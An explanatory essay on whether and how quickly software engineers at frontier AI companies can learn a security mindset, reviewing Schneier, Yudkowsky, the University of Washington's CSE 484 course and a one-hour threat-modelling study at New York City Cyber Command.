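# Teaching software engineers at frontier AI companies to think about security, and how fast it can be done

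## What a security mindset is, and how it differs from following security rules

A security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could deliberately abuse a system, process or request, or make it fail. People usually contrast it with following security rules, which means doing what a policy or checklist says without judging whether it covers the situation. Many people follow the rules without ever developing a security mindset.

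The difference matters at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, because they hold things that criminals and governments would like to copy. These include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also include algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which are found in code, in documents and in people's heads. A well-guarded server does much more to protect the weights than to protect an idea that a whole team discusses over lunch.

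Most engineers on such a team were hired to build things, not to work on security, but an outsider may still try to get access through them. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or information. Phishing is social engineering by email or message, usually to obtain a password or to get someone to open a file. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who does harm, deliberately or through carelessness. Some firms appoint security champions, members of development teams who take on security for their team without being specialists, but they also need to learn the security mindset.

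No frontier AI company seems to have published a trial of teaching its engineers a security mindset. Most of the evidence on whether ordinary software engineers can learn one, and how fast, comes from universities and other workplaces, so applying it to frontier AI companies takes some interpretation.

### Ants by post

The usual starting point is *The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. He remembers opening an ant farm, a children's toy, with a friend. The box held a card to fill in with an address, and the company would mail the ants there. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

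Schneier tells a similar story about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that points to its owner. You're meant to paint it on your valuables as proof that they belong to you. He thought it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

In both stories the product does what its makers wanted. The weakness lies in their assumptions that whoever fills in the card lives at the address and that whoever applies the liquid owns the object. More generally, Schneier argued that good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, while security means thinking about how to make them fail, which is "not natural for engineers". He also suspected that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than technical knowledge.

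These are anecdotes, and the claim about engineers is open to dispute. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* describes developers who question assumptions, think adversarially and worry about whether established practices are safe, and it concludes that developers already have the right frame of mind. But people who post about phishing on question-and-answer sites have already chosen to think about it, and the engineers who need training are more likely to be the ones who never post.

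Other writers use the phrase more loosely. In *Fostering a cyber security mindset* (2017), William Dutton wanted researchers to look beyond lists of safe practices for internet users, towards a mindset that shapes everyday choices. In a later post for HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, he defined it as the attitudes, beliefs and values that motivate people to keep acting securely. Schneier's narrower sense is more useful for engineers, because someone could be strongly motivated to act securely and still see nothing odd about the ant card.

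### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes a security mindset from ordinary paranoia in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber can't see why security needs its own way of thinking, since programmers already try to stop their programs from doing things they didn't expect.

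Coral answers with the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, which allows 2^8,000 possible inputs, about 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10^2,300 of being bad. At a billion random inputs per second, the first failure would take about 10^2,291 seconds to arrive. The universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so random use will in practice never reveal the fault. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to go straight to one of the bad inputs.

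Many programmers imagine attacks, including strange and clever ones, and block each in turn. Yudkowsky calls that ordinary paranoia. He thinks it is the easier half of security, though it is necessary and hard to learn. The other half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

His main example is a file of passwords. A programmer worries that an attacker will read the file, so he puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could go on to encrypt that key and hide the next one, until he had seven keys in seven hiding places. If each hiding place had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all seven would fail together only once in ten million times. But the failures aren't independent. An attacker who has already got the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and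 can get the other keys the same way. The true chance that all seven fail may be close to one in ten.

Coral recommends a one-way hash, a calculation that turns a password into a string of characters and that nobody can reverse in practice. The computer stores only the string. When a user logs in, it repeats the calculation on what the user typed and compares the result with the stored string. An attacker who reads the entire file still has nothing that the system will accept as a password. Coral would protect the file anyway, in case the hash has a hidden flaw, but the passwords' safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

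Yudkowsky takes another case from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The companies could have seen the danger by thinking hard about what mail might end up there, or they could have declined to use an address outside their control, even though it looked harmless. According to the blog, the first way works "if you're clever," while the second "always protects you."

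"Always" is too strong, and Coral concedes elsewhere that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Yudkowsky also has no data. He thinks the deeper half is hard to teach because, roughly, the internet would be in better shape if a few maxims could convey it. His warning is still a problem for anyone planning a short course, because people who learn only ordinary paranoia may overestimate how safe they are.

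Some of the best security rules let programmers apply insights they didn't have themselves. Someone had to think of storing only hashes, but now that it is a rule, a programmer with no security mindset can follow it.

### What professionals say about their own minds

Schneier and Yudkowsky described a type of person from experience. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset taken from the existing literature. The paper identifies three connected activities from the transcripts, which it calls monitoring, investigating and evaluating.

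Monitoring is watching for anomalies that might matter for security. Investigating is finding out whether an anomaly comes from a real flaw, and evaluating is working out how much that flaw matters in its wider setting. With the ant card, Schneier notices that the form asks for an address but no proof. He could then find out whether the company checks orders in some other way. Finally, he might decide that unwanted ants are only a nuisance, but that the same gap in a bank's procedure for replacing lost cards would be serious.

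According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, these activities develop in different ways and have different consequences for the people who do them. The professionals mentioned curiosity when describing how they came to think this way. *Article Review #1*, a student's summary of the study and therefore weak evidence, adds that they described learning through communities and mentors. If that is right, much of the learning happens with other people and over time, which is hard to reproduce in a slide deck.

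The interviewees mostly spoke well of their mindset, but they also reported pressure on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. Schoenmakers and colleagues note that earlier writing on the subject had not mentioned these drawbacks. They are plausible, since a person who routinely asks how a request could be a trick will sometimes suspect a friend. Employers can add to the strain. Von Preuschen (2024) describes how seeing staff as the weakest link has led organisations to adopt cumbersome procedures and frighten people into compliance, and warns that the resulting emotions affect more than security.

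The study can't show that the mindset makes anyone better at the job, because all 21 participants already believed they had it, there was no comparison group, and the evidence is self-reported. The participants had also made careers in security, which is rather different from what an AI company asks of product engineers when it retrains them in a short course.

### The objection that no such thing exists

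Arne Padmos, in *Against Mindset* (2018), thinks the field accepted the idea of a security mindset too quickly. He calls it a social construct, the belief that a single attitude lets a person think like an attacker, and sees little evidence that the construct is a good one. He would replace it with several security-relevant attitudes, each belonging to a role in a system's life cycle, and use those to shape what students learn.

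This has some merit, because finding holes and building things without holes seem to be separate talents. The *security mindset* page on LessWrong, a forum largely about reasoning and AI, describes a tight security argument as one that reaches a meaningful guarantee from a few assumptions, each of them very certain. It notes that constructing such an argument takes a different mindset from hunting for flaws. Yudkowsky's two halves also suggest that the talents are separate.

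Research on personnel selection gives a little numerical support. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reviews an earlier study that compared 12 measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in cyber security jobs. Learning orientation had a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings, conscientiousness 0.30, problem-solving 0.29 and error detection 0.23. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings. Even learning orientation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings (0.32 squared), so it seems more likely that several traits each contribute modestly than that one trait dominates. However, none of the measures listed here tested the security mindset itself, so a single dominant trait remains possible.

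If Padmos is right, there is no single skill for a course in "the security mindset" to teach, and a company should start with the skills each role needs. An engineer who writes the access controls for model weights would practise designs that depend on few assumptions, and a researcher who gives public talks would practise deciding what to leave out. It would also be unwise to expect one skill to carry over much to another, or to assume that the researcher is ready to give talks because she did well at finding bugs.

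The interviews by Schoenmakers and colleagues offer evidence both for and against Padmos's objection. The three activities they identify develop differently, but they also describe the three as interconnected, and 21 people recognised themselves in one short description. A trainer probably doesn't have to settle whether the security mindset is one thing or several. But to address Padmos's objection, the trainer needs to say which behaviour, in which job, the training is supposed to change.

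### A message asking for a training log

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gets a chat message one evening, with the name and photo of a colleague on a neighbouring team. The sender writes that her training run has become unstable and she needs a fix by morning, and asks him for the log from last month's big run. A training log is the record of a run, and it might include the settings, the model's error hour by hour, and notes on what broke and how the team fixed it. It doesn't contain the weights, but it could still show a competitor a fair part of how the model was trained.

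A rule-follower thinks of the company's security policy, which forbids sending weights or source code to outsiders. A log is neither of those, and the colleague isn't an outsider, so the rule-follower sends the file without violating the policy.

Someone with a security mindset asks what the message would look like if it were a fraud, and realizes it would look the same. A stranger who had taken over the colleague's account would have her name and photograph, and enough old messages to copy how she writes. He also asks why she needs the log from him, when her team can presumably open it themselves, and what an outsider could do with it. The deadline may be real, but an impostor would want one too. So he calls her on the number in the staff directory, not on any number in the message.

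So far he has practised ordinary paranoia, and done it well. The other half of Yudkowsky's distinction would lead him to ask why the company's secrets should depend on his guess about who is typing. The logs could sit in a store that checks each person's permission, and engineers could send a link instead of a copy. If the colleague has permission, she can open the log. If she doesn't, neither can an impostor using her name. This doesn't stop an intruder who fully controls an account that has permission, so the phone call, or a second proof of identity at the store, is still needed.

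The rule "Never send run data by message; point to the store" works better here than judgment. One reason is that people are bad at knowing what an attacker wants. Lisa Plaggemier, who came to security from marketing, objects in The CyberWire's podcast *Threat Vector* (2025) to the advice that people need unique passwords only for their important accounts. She says that what they consider important is probably not what a criminal considers important. An engineer who looks at a log every day may likewise see nothing in it worth stealing, but the rule still covers it.

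Another reason is that the attacker can try many times. Suppose each engineer sees through 95 of every 100 such messages, an excellent rate, and the attacker writes to twenty engineers. If their chances of being fooled are independent, the probability that at least one sends the file is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If better training raised the rate to 99 in 100, the probability would still be about 18 per cent. A rule that engineers follow whether or not they are suspicious avoids this problem, at least for the requests it covers, because it doesn't depend on their recognising the fake. With a rule, an engineer also doesn't have to tell a colleague that he doubts who she is.

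A security rule fails when a request takes a form the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose a friendly stranger at a conference asks an engineer over a drink how his team got past a training instability. The stranger hasn't asked for run data or sent a message, so rules about those don't apply, and the engineer likes talking about his work. *Moving from a human as problem to a human as solution* (Zimmermann and Renaud, 2019) found that organisations generally regard individual people as a problem and respond mostly by adding layers and policies to control them. Staff who know security only as controls like these have had no practice in handling the stranger's question.

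### Flaws, deception and secrets

Handling the training log securely takes three skills that are easy to confuse. One is finding flaws in systems, such as noticing that anybody on the network can copy the logs. Of the three, this is the closest to what developers already do. The best-known way to teach it in a classroom is threat modelling, a structured way to list what needs protection, who might attack it, how, and what would stop them. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) recommends teaching threat modelling to software engineers because it reveals a design's risks early, whereas many industries still wait for something to go wrong and then fix it.

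Noticing an attempt to deceive you is different from studying a diagram, because you have to judge a person, who may be pleasant and in a hurry, with little time to think. Companies commonly have employees practise this with simulated phishing, sometimes with embedded training, a lesson that appears when an employee falls for the fake message. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* reports that military cyber security staff were more suspicious than other military personnel, and that suspicion rose with years of service in cyber roles. The job may teach suspicion, or more trusting people may leave. Suspicion is only useful when it is directed at the right messages, and a person who doubts everything gets little done.

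Operational security, or OPSEC, means keeping an adversary from piecing together secrets from what people say, show, publish or leave lying around. The conference stranger was practising elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in ordinary conversation without them noticing the purpose. To resist him, an engineer only has to know which parts of his work he doesn't discuss. He doesn't need to find a flaw in anything, or even decide that the stranger is lying.

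Skill at finding flaws can even conflict with discretion. Jeff Kaufman's *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) lists habits that computer security people admire but that would be bad in biosecurity, the field concerned with dangerous pathogens. They break into new systems to fix them. They also publish in depth how they found a weakness so that others can find similar ones, perhaps after giving the maker 90 days to repair it. Publishing works well for software that the maker can patch, but a company can't take back a research idea once a rival has understood it. An AI company that taught its engineers all of computer security culture would therefore be teaching some of them to disclose research it needs to keep secret.

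### How fast is quick, and what counts as having learned

Learning "quickly" can mean hours in a single training session, weeks in which a company takes engineers off their normal work, or a university term of classes alongside other subjects. Professionals who describe how they themselves learned often mean years. In *The Security Mindset: A Field Guide for Junior Engineers*, tmart234, writing from medical device security, says that anyone can learn to run a tool in an afternoon, but that thinking like a security engineer takes years of deliberate practice. That is one practitioner's opinion about training specialists, and a developer who needs to handle one kind of request safely has much less to learn.

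Training a thousand engineers for one hour each takes about half a year of one person's work, if a working year has 2,000 hours. Training them for two full weeks each takes 40 years of work. A company in a race can spare the hour without noticing, but it will want some evidence that the training works before it commits to two weeks.

People's confidence in their security judgment is a poor guide to how good it is. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), students had to judge whether to authorise add-on packages of instructions, settings and code for AI agents. Before the exercise they rated themselves highest on making that decision, but the results suggest that they weren't well prepared for it. Afterwards six of them were more specific about what to check. The report's explanation is that they already had the inspection habits and needed to apply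 them to a new kind of object. That is mildly encouraging for anyone retraining experienced engineers. *ImmuniFraug* (2026), on teaching students to recognise fraud, cites earlier work by Canfield and colleagues in which people were often highly confident when they misjudged malicious emails.

Knowledge is a better measure, but still a limited one. Researchers can assess it by setting questions or getting people to talk. For *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (2021), researchers interviewed computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, about what hackers are likely to try, and had them write down the words they associate with computer security. These methods show how people think about security once a researcher has raised the subject, but the engineer with the chat message has to think of it without being prompted.

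How engineers behave in a test is a closer measure of mindset. The test might be a piece of code with a planted flaw, or a fake phishing message on an ordinary working day. *Building cybersecurity culture in science-driven organizations* (Help Net Security, 2025) describes a science-based company that tracks phishing simulation results, response times and the number of concerns staff report. The company also gauges changes in mindset from employee feedback and engagement during training, but these may mainly reflect whether people enjoyed the session.

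The most demanding standard is behaviour months later, when the lesson is no longer fresh and nobody has announced a test. Waiting that long is inconvenient for most trainers. Chen's dissertation on anti-phishing training shows that different measures can give different results even within one experiment. Chen surveyed employees at three points in time and sent them three phishing tests while they worked. Employees in both kinds of training became more confident in their own ability and reported more of the test messages than an untrained control group did. Only the role-playing version beat the control group on people's intention to seek help, so the plainer training could be judged a success or a failure depending on which result was used.

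All of this is easiest for phishing, where a click leaves a record. It is harder for flaws in code, since nobody knows how many remain. It is hardest for confidential information, because an engineer who gives away a good idea over a drink will usually never find out that he did.

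## A university course that set out to teach the security mindset

CSE 484 is an undergraduate course in computer security at the University of Washington. Tadayoshi Kohno, who taught it in the late 2000s, covered cryptography, web security and the other usual topics, but he also wanted his students to learn a security mindset. In *How to think like a security professional*, a 2007 post on the course blog, he explained that some of the technical material would be out of date in ten years, whereas students could keep the mindset for life. He didn't expect them to fix every problem they found. Graduates can ask a specialist for help with a hole in a design, but only if they notice it.

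An AI company could reasonably want the same from its product engineers, though the course takes longer than most companies would like. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) describes it as an optional ten-week course for students near the end of their degrees, who have already studied programming, data structures and computer architecture. At ten hours a week, it would take a student 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

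### The security review

Kohno introduced the main exercise with an imaginary product, the Miracle Foo. He wanted students who saw an advertisement for it to think of a particular attack that could subvert it, whereas most people would wonder whether they'd like to own one.

To practise, students wrote security reviews of real products. The spring 2025 version of the assignment, the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*, has nine parts. Students choose a product and summarise it in a paragraph or two, stating any assumptions about how it works. Before they think about attackers, they name at least two benefits and two harms the product could bring when it works as intended, and say who would be affected.

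Then they list at least two assets, the things worth protecting, and set a security goal for each. They describe at least two threats, each with an adversary who might carry it out. They look for at least two weaknesses and suggest defences that the product could have or may already have. They judge how serious and likely the resulting attacks are. They finish with wider questions, such as the ethics of the product and how the technology might change.

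The students don't have to check whether a weakness is real, so beginners can review a medical implant that they could never take apart. But they may never find out whether they were right.

The teachers kept changing how much of the exercise students did and who read their work. In a forerunner, the University of Washington's *CSE P590 (Winter 2007)*, students reviewed three products over the term and presented each review to the class. In the other weeks, they wrote down what had surprised them in their classmates' reviews and suggested further attacks. In winter 2008, every CSE 484 student had to contribute a story or comment each week to the University of Washington's *UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog* (2007), which anyone could read. Its reviews range from online voting and tax filing to urban chicken coops and Hollywood awards ceremonies.

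By 2010 Kohno had replaced the blog with a forum because the blog hadn't produced enough discussion. The instructions in the University of Washington's *The Context for Security* compare using the forum to moving to France to learn French. Students who reviewed a product that a classmate had already covered had to add something new, such as an attack or a defence. In 2013, according to the University of Washington's *Homework 1*, students did the assignment early in the term and again after they had learned more. Comparing each student's two attempts would have given a rough measure of progress, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

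An AI company can't have its engineers post reviews of its own systems' weaknesses on a public blog. It could copy the 2007 version, though, in which classmates heard and criticised every review.

### A car for a surname

Schneier singled out one of the 2008 reviews in his essay, which made the ant farm famous among security people. A warning light had come on in the student's car, and her husband had left it at a Toyota dealership. When she walked over to collect it, she realised she had left her purse at home and had no identification. She gave the attendant her surname, the warranty covered the repair, and she drove away, even though the dealership's records held only her husband's name, which is plainly a man's.

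The University of Washington student's *Security Review* (2008) describes how a thief could do the same. He could stand near the counter in the morning and listen, or try a few common surnames. He could also ride in the customers' shuttle van, give a false name and wait for someone to reply with their real one. The student thought the thieves might be anyone from an organised gang to young people looking for fun.

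She then concluded that the dealership didn't need to change anything. She reasoned that the owner would discover the theft when they came to collect the car, the police would look out for the number plate, the cameras might have recorded the thief, and prison sentences for car theft are long. She also cited figures that 1.3 million cars are stolen each year in the United States and two-thirds of them are recovered.

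That reasoning is open to question, since nearly all of these defences act after the car is gone, and by her own figure a third of stolen cars are never recovered. Schneier also had doubts, about the dealership's liability and insurance, but he regarded those as matters of domain expertise. He cared that she had noticed the gap and questioned it. Her restraint also has value. One commenter on Kohno's 2007 post objected that trust is the most efficient way for people to deal with each other, and that a security mindset would destroy it. This student found a gap and thought it through without trying to change the dealership's trusting habits.

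Her review can't show that the course gave her the ability. She may already have been the sort of person who notices such things. She also had something to write every week, and that reason to look around disappears when term ends.

### Whether anyone can learn it

Schneier had often wondered how much of the security mindset is innate, and he thought it was much harder to teach than technical knowledge, so CSE 484 interested him. But he didn't think teaching it was impossible. In the same essay, he wrote that there was nothing magical about Kohno's class and that anyone could exercise the mindset by trying to look at the world as an attacker would.

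He made the same comparison in an interview eight years later. He told Severance (2016), in *Bruce Schneier*, that someone who gets a job securing private network connections can easily pick up how they work, and that the hard part is learning how to think about security. The published interview also makes two stronger claims, that nobody can teach the mindset directly and that it takes a long time to develop, but these are Severance's words, though they are easy to mistake for Schneier's. Schneier himself recalled one kind of teaching, a class in which students had to come in the next day and write down the first hundred digits of pi. They couldn't memorise that many overnight, so they had to cheat, and they failed if the teacher caught them.

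One person who had taken a computer security class objected online that Schneier seemed to have taught mostly government and law, so he may have had little experience to base his comparison on. They also said that the exam marks in their class had a single peak, whereas two might be expected if people either had the gift or lacked it.

The complaint about experience is fair, because Schneier offered no evidence from teaching. The argument from exam marks is weaker, because a largely inherited trait, such as height, doesn't have to divide people into two groups. A computer security exam also tests a good deal of technical knowledge, which Schneier agrees is teachable.

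Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, raised a slightly different doubt in *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the blog Shostack + Friends. He objected that people tell engineers to think like an attacker as though engineers already knew how, but he didn't claim that it can't be taught. He had been asking people to think like a professional chef instead, and found that most had no idea how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour. He thought Kohno might be succeeding, but the course took a university term or more, and he had seen no report on how it had gone. Shostack preferred to start engineers from something they already know, the design of their own software.

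In a comment under Shostack's post, John Kelsey, a former security consultant, wrote that he used to find serious problems by sitting down with a system's designer and repeatedly asking why an attacker couldn't do this or that. The second or third question often exposed a flaw. The designer had often known everything needed to find it, but designers tend to like their systems, so they had spent their time thinking of reasons an attack would fail.

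If Kelsey is right, many engineers lack the habit of asking questions rather than knowledge, and a colleague with a list of awkward questions could quickly supply part of that habit. He was less hopeful about the rest. He suspected, without data, that the urge to break things is more like a talent, which people can develop or ignore but probably can't create. He had known brilliant people without it. His example of someone who has it was a person who enjoys an attack enough to keep working on it in the shower until the water runs cold.

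A company doesn't need a thousand people like that, but Kelsey's experience suggests one limit of the product reviews. CSE 484 students usually reviewed things other people had made, while an engineer at work has to find fault with a system he built and is probably proud of.

### What students notice without a course

*Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, 2025) looked at what students can do before anyone teaches them security. The participants were 15 computer science undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest. Only two had taken a course related to security, in both cases cryptography.

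Each student spent an hour on a video call with a researcher, thinking aloud while working on the code of a text adventure game. Some old video games couldn't save a player's progress, so they displayed a passcode that the player could type in later to resume from the same place. In the students' code, the passcode was the name of the level. They had to make sure that only passcodes produced by the game would work, and the instructions warned them that players would try to cheat. The students could look things up online but couldn't use chatbots, which might have listed the attacks and defences for them.

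One student typed the name of a late level as his passcode, and the game took him straight there. Seven discovered while playing that they could restore their health to any number. Eleven disguised the passcode, three of them with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. It's a poor defence, because a player who knows what his own passcode stands for can work out the shift. One of the three guessed that his cipher was "completely useless by most cryptographic standards".

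Jensen and colleagues counted a student as showing "threat perception" if the student described an attack, tried one, admitted a weakness or recognised that the task was about security. Thirteen of the 15 students did at least one of these, and the same 13 made at least one design choice to improve security. The other two treated the job as ordinary programming, and one of them assumed there were "no crazy people" who would create a million saved games.

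The researchers set a low threshold for an attack, so a student who typed in an absurd health number to see what would happen counted as having performed one. They deliberately didn't judge whether anyone's finished code was secure. They had also told students about the adversary in advance, a warning that real attackers don't give.

When the students put the task into their own words at the start of the session, nine of the 15 didn't describe it as involving security or preventing cheating, although they had just read the warning aloud. Both students who had taken cryptography were among the nine. Jensen and colleagues suspected that cryptography had narrowed those two students' thinking about attacks and defences. Two people are far too few to establish that, but if it were true, it would be a problem for a course made up mainly of techniques.

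The study gives some hope that training can be quick, because building on what people already half know should take less time than starting from nothing. Jensen and colleagues suggest a few short lectures and a single assignment in which students build a program, attack each other's programs and repair their own, but they didn't test this. Their results also make CSE 484 harder to judge. If most students can think of some attacks before taking any course, good reviews at the end of term don't show that the course taught them to.

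### What a term of teaching changes

In 2010 Kohno replaced the reviews in the second half of the course with science fiction. Groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology, imagined it in use some decades ahead, and outlined a story in which it had unexpected consequences. Kohno and his co-author Brian David Johnson, of Intel, argued that threat modelling helps only people who realise there may be a threat to model. It can also leave out how people will feel about a defence. For example, a patient with a wireless heart implant can't lose a password tattooed on their skin, but the tattoo might remind some patients of concentration camps.

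Kohno and Johnson judged from student feedback and their own "subjective observations" that the stories had made students think more broadly about security risks. Many students enjoyed the project, though some hadn't expected so much creative writing in a computer science course. Such feedback can't show that students later notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

According to Jensen and colleagues, other researchers who tested students before and after a lesson mostly tested recall of simple facts. In *Entailing Security Mindset in Foundational CS Courses*, Pournaghshband and Pournaghshband planned to measure more than recall. Their beginners write a small banking program, and the teacher then shows them how to break it. In one step, they enter a very long passphrase. The program has reserved a fixed amount of memory for the passphrase, so the extra characters overwrite the memory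 that follows, and the program crashes. An attacker who chose those characters carefully might instead take over the computer. The class finds the lines of code responsible and works out how to fix them, but students are graded only on ordinary programming.

Pournaghshband and Pournaghshband gave students a questionnaire before and after the assignment, with statements such as "I am eager and willing to understand computer security concepts". Agreeing with such a statement shows eagerness, which is easier to change than skill. The researchers also planned to examine the test cases that students wrote for their own programs. This is a better measure, because students have to think of a hostile input before they can test for it. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the method.

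Their assignment also contains a mistake that a security mindset should catch. Students name each customer's file with a one-way hash of the account number, which the instructions describe as worthless to an intruder because nobody can reverse it. The teachers knew the technique but had stopped questioning that assumption. Account numbers have ten digits, so an intruder can hash all 10^10 possibilities and look for matches, which takes less than three hours at a million hashes a second.

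*I Don't Know Too Much About It* reports interviews with 20 students, ten of whom had taken a security course. Only two students couldn't write down a single word about computer security, and neither had taken a course. But the interviews can't isolate the effect of the courses, because the researchers didn't ask what the courses had covered and chose not to count how many students held each view. The students already shared many attitudes with professional developers, including a readiness to trust other people's code. An AI company's new recruits probably arrive with those attitudes too.

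The students of CSE 484 had also chosen to take it. In the Computer Science Teachers Association's *Privacy, Protection, and Personal Safety* (2013), a colleague of Kohno's reported that the course regularly filled up on the first day of registration, and attributed this partly to the fashionable subject and partly to Kohno's creativity as a teacher. The University of Washington shares the exercise in its *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, so other teachers can use it, but a company that did so would lack both Kohno and a class of students so eager to enroll.

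That popularity could have made the course easy to evaluate. If the university had assigned places by lottery, the students who missed out would have been a comparison group just as keen as those who got in. Researchers could have given both groups a programming task that didn't mention security, then asked their employers years later how often each student had raised a security problem before a product shipped. The students who posted reviews in 2008 are well into their careers, and nobody seems to have checked whether they kept the mindset for life, as Kohno hoped they would.

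## One hour of threat-modelling training at New York City Cyber Command

In 2017, researchers mostly from the University of Maryland tried a much shorter form of training than CSE 484. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes how they gave staff at New York City Cyber Command a one-hour lesson in threat modelling, then looked at what had changed 30 and 120 days later.

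Cyber Command defends the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. It had 67 staff and relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines. None of the study's participants had ever used a threat-modelling method at work.

### The lesson and the session after it

Twenty-five volunteers completed the study. Eighteen were technicians, such as network administrators and security engineers, and the rest were managers, policy staff and administrators. On average they had worked in IT and security for nearly 15 years. They began with a survey about their jobs, how they protected the city's systems and how capable they felt. Thirteen weren't sure which policies or programmes they should use to assess the city's security.

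The instructor had watched the staff at work for four days, but taught with made-up cases to avoid hinting at the "right" answers for Cyber Command. The class worked through one case with the instructor, and groups worked through a second, about an online shop, on their own.

Each participant then applied the method to their own job in an individual session of up to an hour. An interviewer repeated their answers back to draw out more detail but added no ideas. Participants finished in just under 37 minutes on average.

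So the training took up to two hours, and the second hour, the individual session, may have mattered more. Without prompting, 24 of the 25 participants said that this session had helped them understand the method better than the class alone. It also takes more staff time, because each participant needs their own interviewer.

### The Center of Gravity method

The researchers taught Center of Gravity, a method from nineteenth-century military strategy. They chose it partly because it helps an organisation decide what to defend first. They couldn't compare it with other methods because the city wanted to limit the time staff spent away from their duties.

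The instructor explained the method with the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*. The user first writes down the organisation's long-term aim, or end state, and an objective that serves it. The Empire wants peace and stability throughout the galaxy, so its objective is to eliminate the rebels. Next the user lists every asset that helps, whether or not it relates to security. The Empire has fighters, stormtroopers, Darth Vader and the Death Star, a space station that can destroy planets. The center of gravity is the asset that the others depend on to reach the objective, which here is the Death Star.

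The user then lists what that asset does, which are its critical capabilities, and what it uses to do those things, which are its critical requirements. The Death Star, for example, destroys planets using a superlaser, special crystals and engineers. For each requirement, the user asks what would stop it from working as intended. The answers are critical vulnerabilities, such as the exhaust port on the Death Star's surface through which an attacker can reach the superlaser.

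The user considers attackers only at this stage. A threat capability is something that could exploit the vulnerability, such as firing a weapon into the port. A threat requirement is what the attacker needs to do that, such as a small fighter aircraft. Accidents and badly trained staff also count as threats. Finally, the user writes a defence plan, which for the Empire might mean hiding the port or putting guns around it.

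The table below shows how one participant, a security analyst, applied the method to his own job. It sets his answers beside invented ones for an engineer at an AI company who prepares new models for testing and whose account can read the model weights.

| Step | Security analyst in New York | Engineer at an AI company (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Defend workstations and respond to threats | Get models to the testing team without letting anyone else copy the weights |
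| Assets | Network traffic inspectors, log collectors, software that detects attacks on workstations | Laptop, account, weight store, copying program, test machines |
| Center of gravity | The detection software | The account, because everything else reaches the weights through it |
| Critical capability | Blocks intrusions | Proves to the store that a request comes from the engineer |
| Critical requirement | Up-to-date descriptions of known threats | A login token, a small file on the laptop that keeps him logged in |
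| Critical vulnerability | Someone could corrupt the descriptions | Anyone who copies the token can pose as him |
| Threat capability | Tampering with updates | Running a malicious program on the laptop |
| Threat requirement | Access to the update mechanism | Getting him to install the program |
| Defence plan | Verify each update before using it | Have the store send weights only to approved test machines, and only after a colleague agrees |

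The engineer has to word his objective carefully, because the method identifies whatever would stop the center of gravity from working. If he had written only "get models to the testing team on time", he would probably have listed power cuts and broken disks but not theft. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the testing team still gets its model on time. An AI company using this method would need to include secrecy in the objective from the start.

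Participants also tended to focus on what was closest to their own work. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a digital tool such as a firewall or a server as their center of gravity, while four of the six people in support roles chose something like relationships, funding or policies. One security engineer doubted that the method suited cloud computing, where part of what he was defending was "somewhere out there". An AI company that keeps its weights on rented computers has the same problem.

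### How good the threat models were

Right after the training, 23 of the 25 participants said the method was useful in their daily work, and a month later 24 did. Their average confidence in their ability to mitigate threats rose by about 30 per cent after the training and was still 26 per cent above its starting level a month later. But people who have just spent an hour with a researcher may be inclined to answer favourably, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledge.

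To judge the quality of the participants' work, the researchers removed the names and gave it to two senior leaders at Cyber Command, who had also learned the method. The leaders together rated each part from 0 to 5. They accepted 22 of the 25 centers of gravity, all 25 sets of vulnerabilities, 23 descriptions of threats and 24 defence plans. The researchers had included work from one fictitious participant, which the leaders rejected.

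Many of those high marks were only just passes. The leaders gave 12 of the 25 sets of vulnerabilities the lowest rating that counted as accurate, "somewhat likely" to stop the participant from doing the job. They thought only 16 of the plans were detailed enough to carry out. One security analyst's plan consisted of testing a backup system, "better change control" and "better roll back procedures".

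The leaders also judged only what the participants had written down, and an accurate threat model can still omit the route that a thief will use. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) checks for omissions by modelling an application with deliberate weaknesses and counting how many the threat model covers. The paper uses this method to compare two software tools, but a trainer could use it to test people before and after a lesson.

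Twelve participants said they had understood something about their work that they had never considered. For example, an administrator with no technical role realised what could happen because a wiki and a shared drive were open to everyone. Of the 13 who reported nothing new, seven thought the method just rearranged ideas they already knew.

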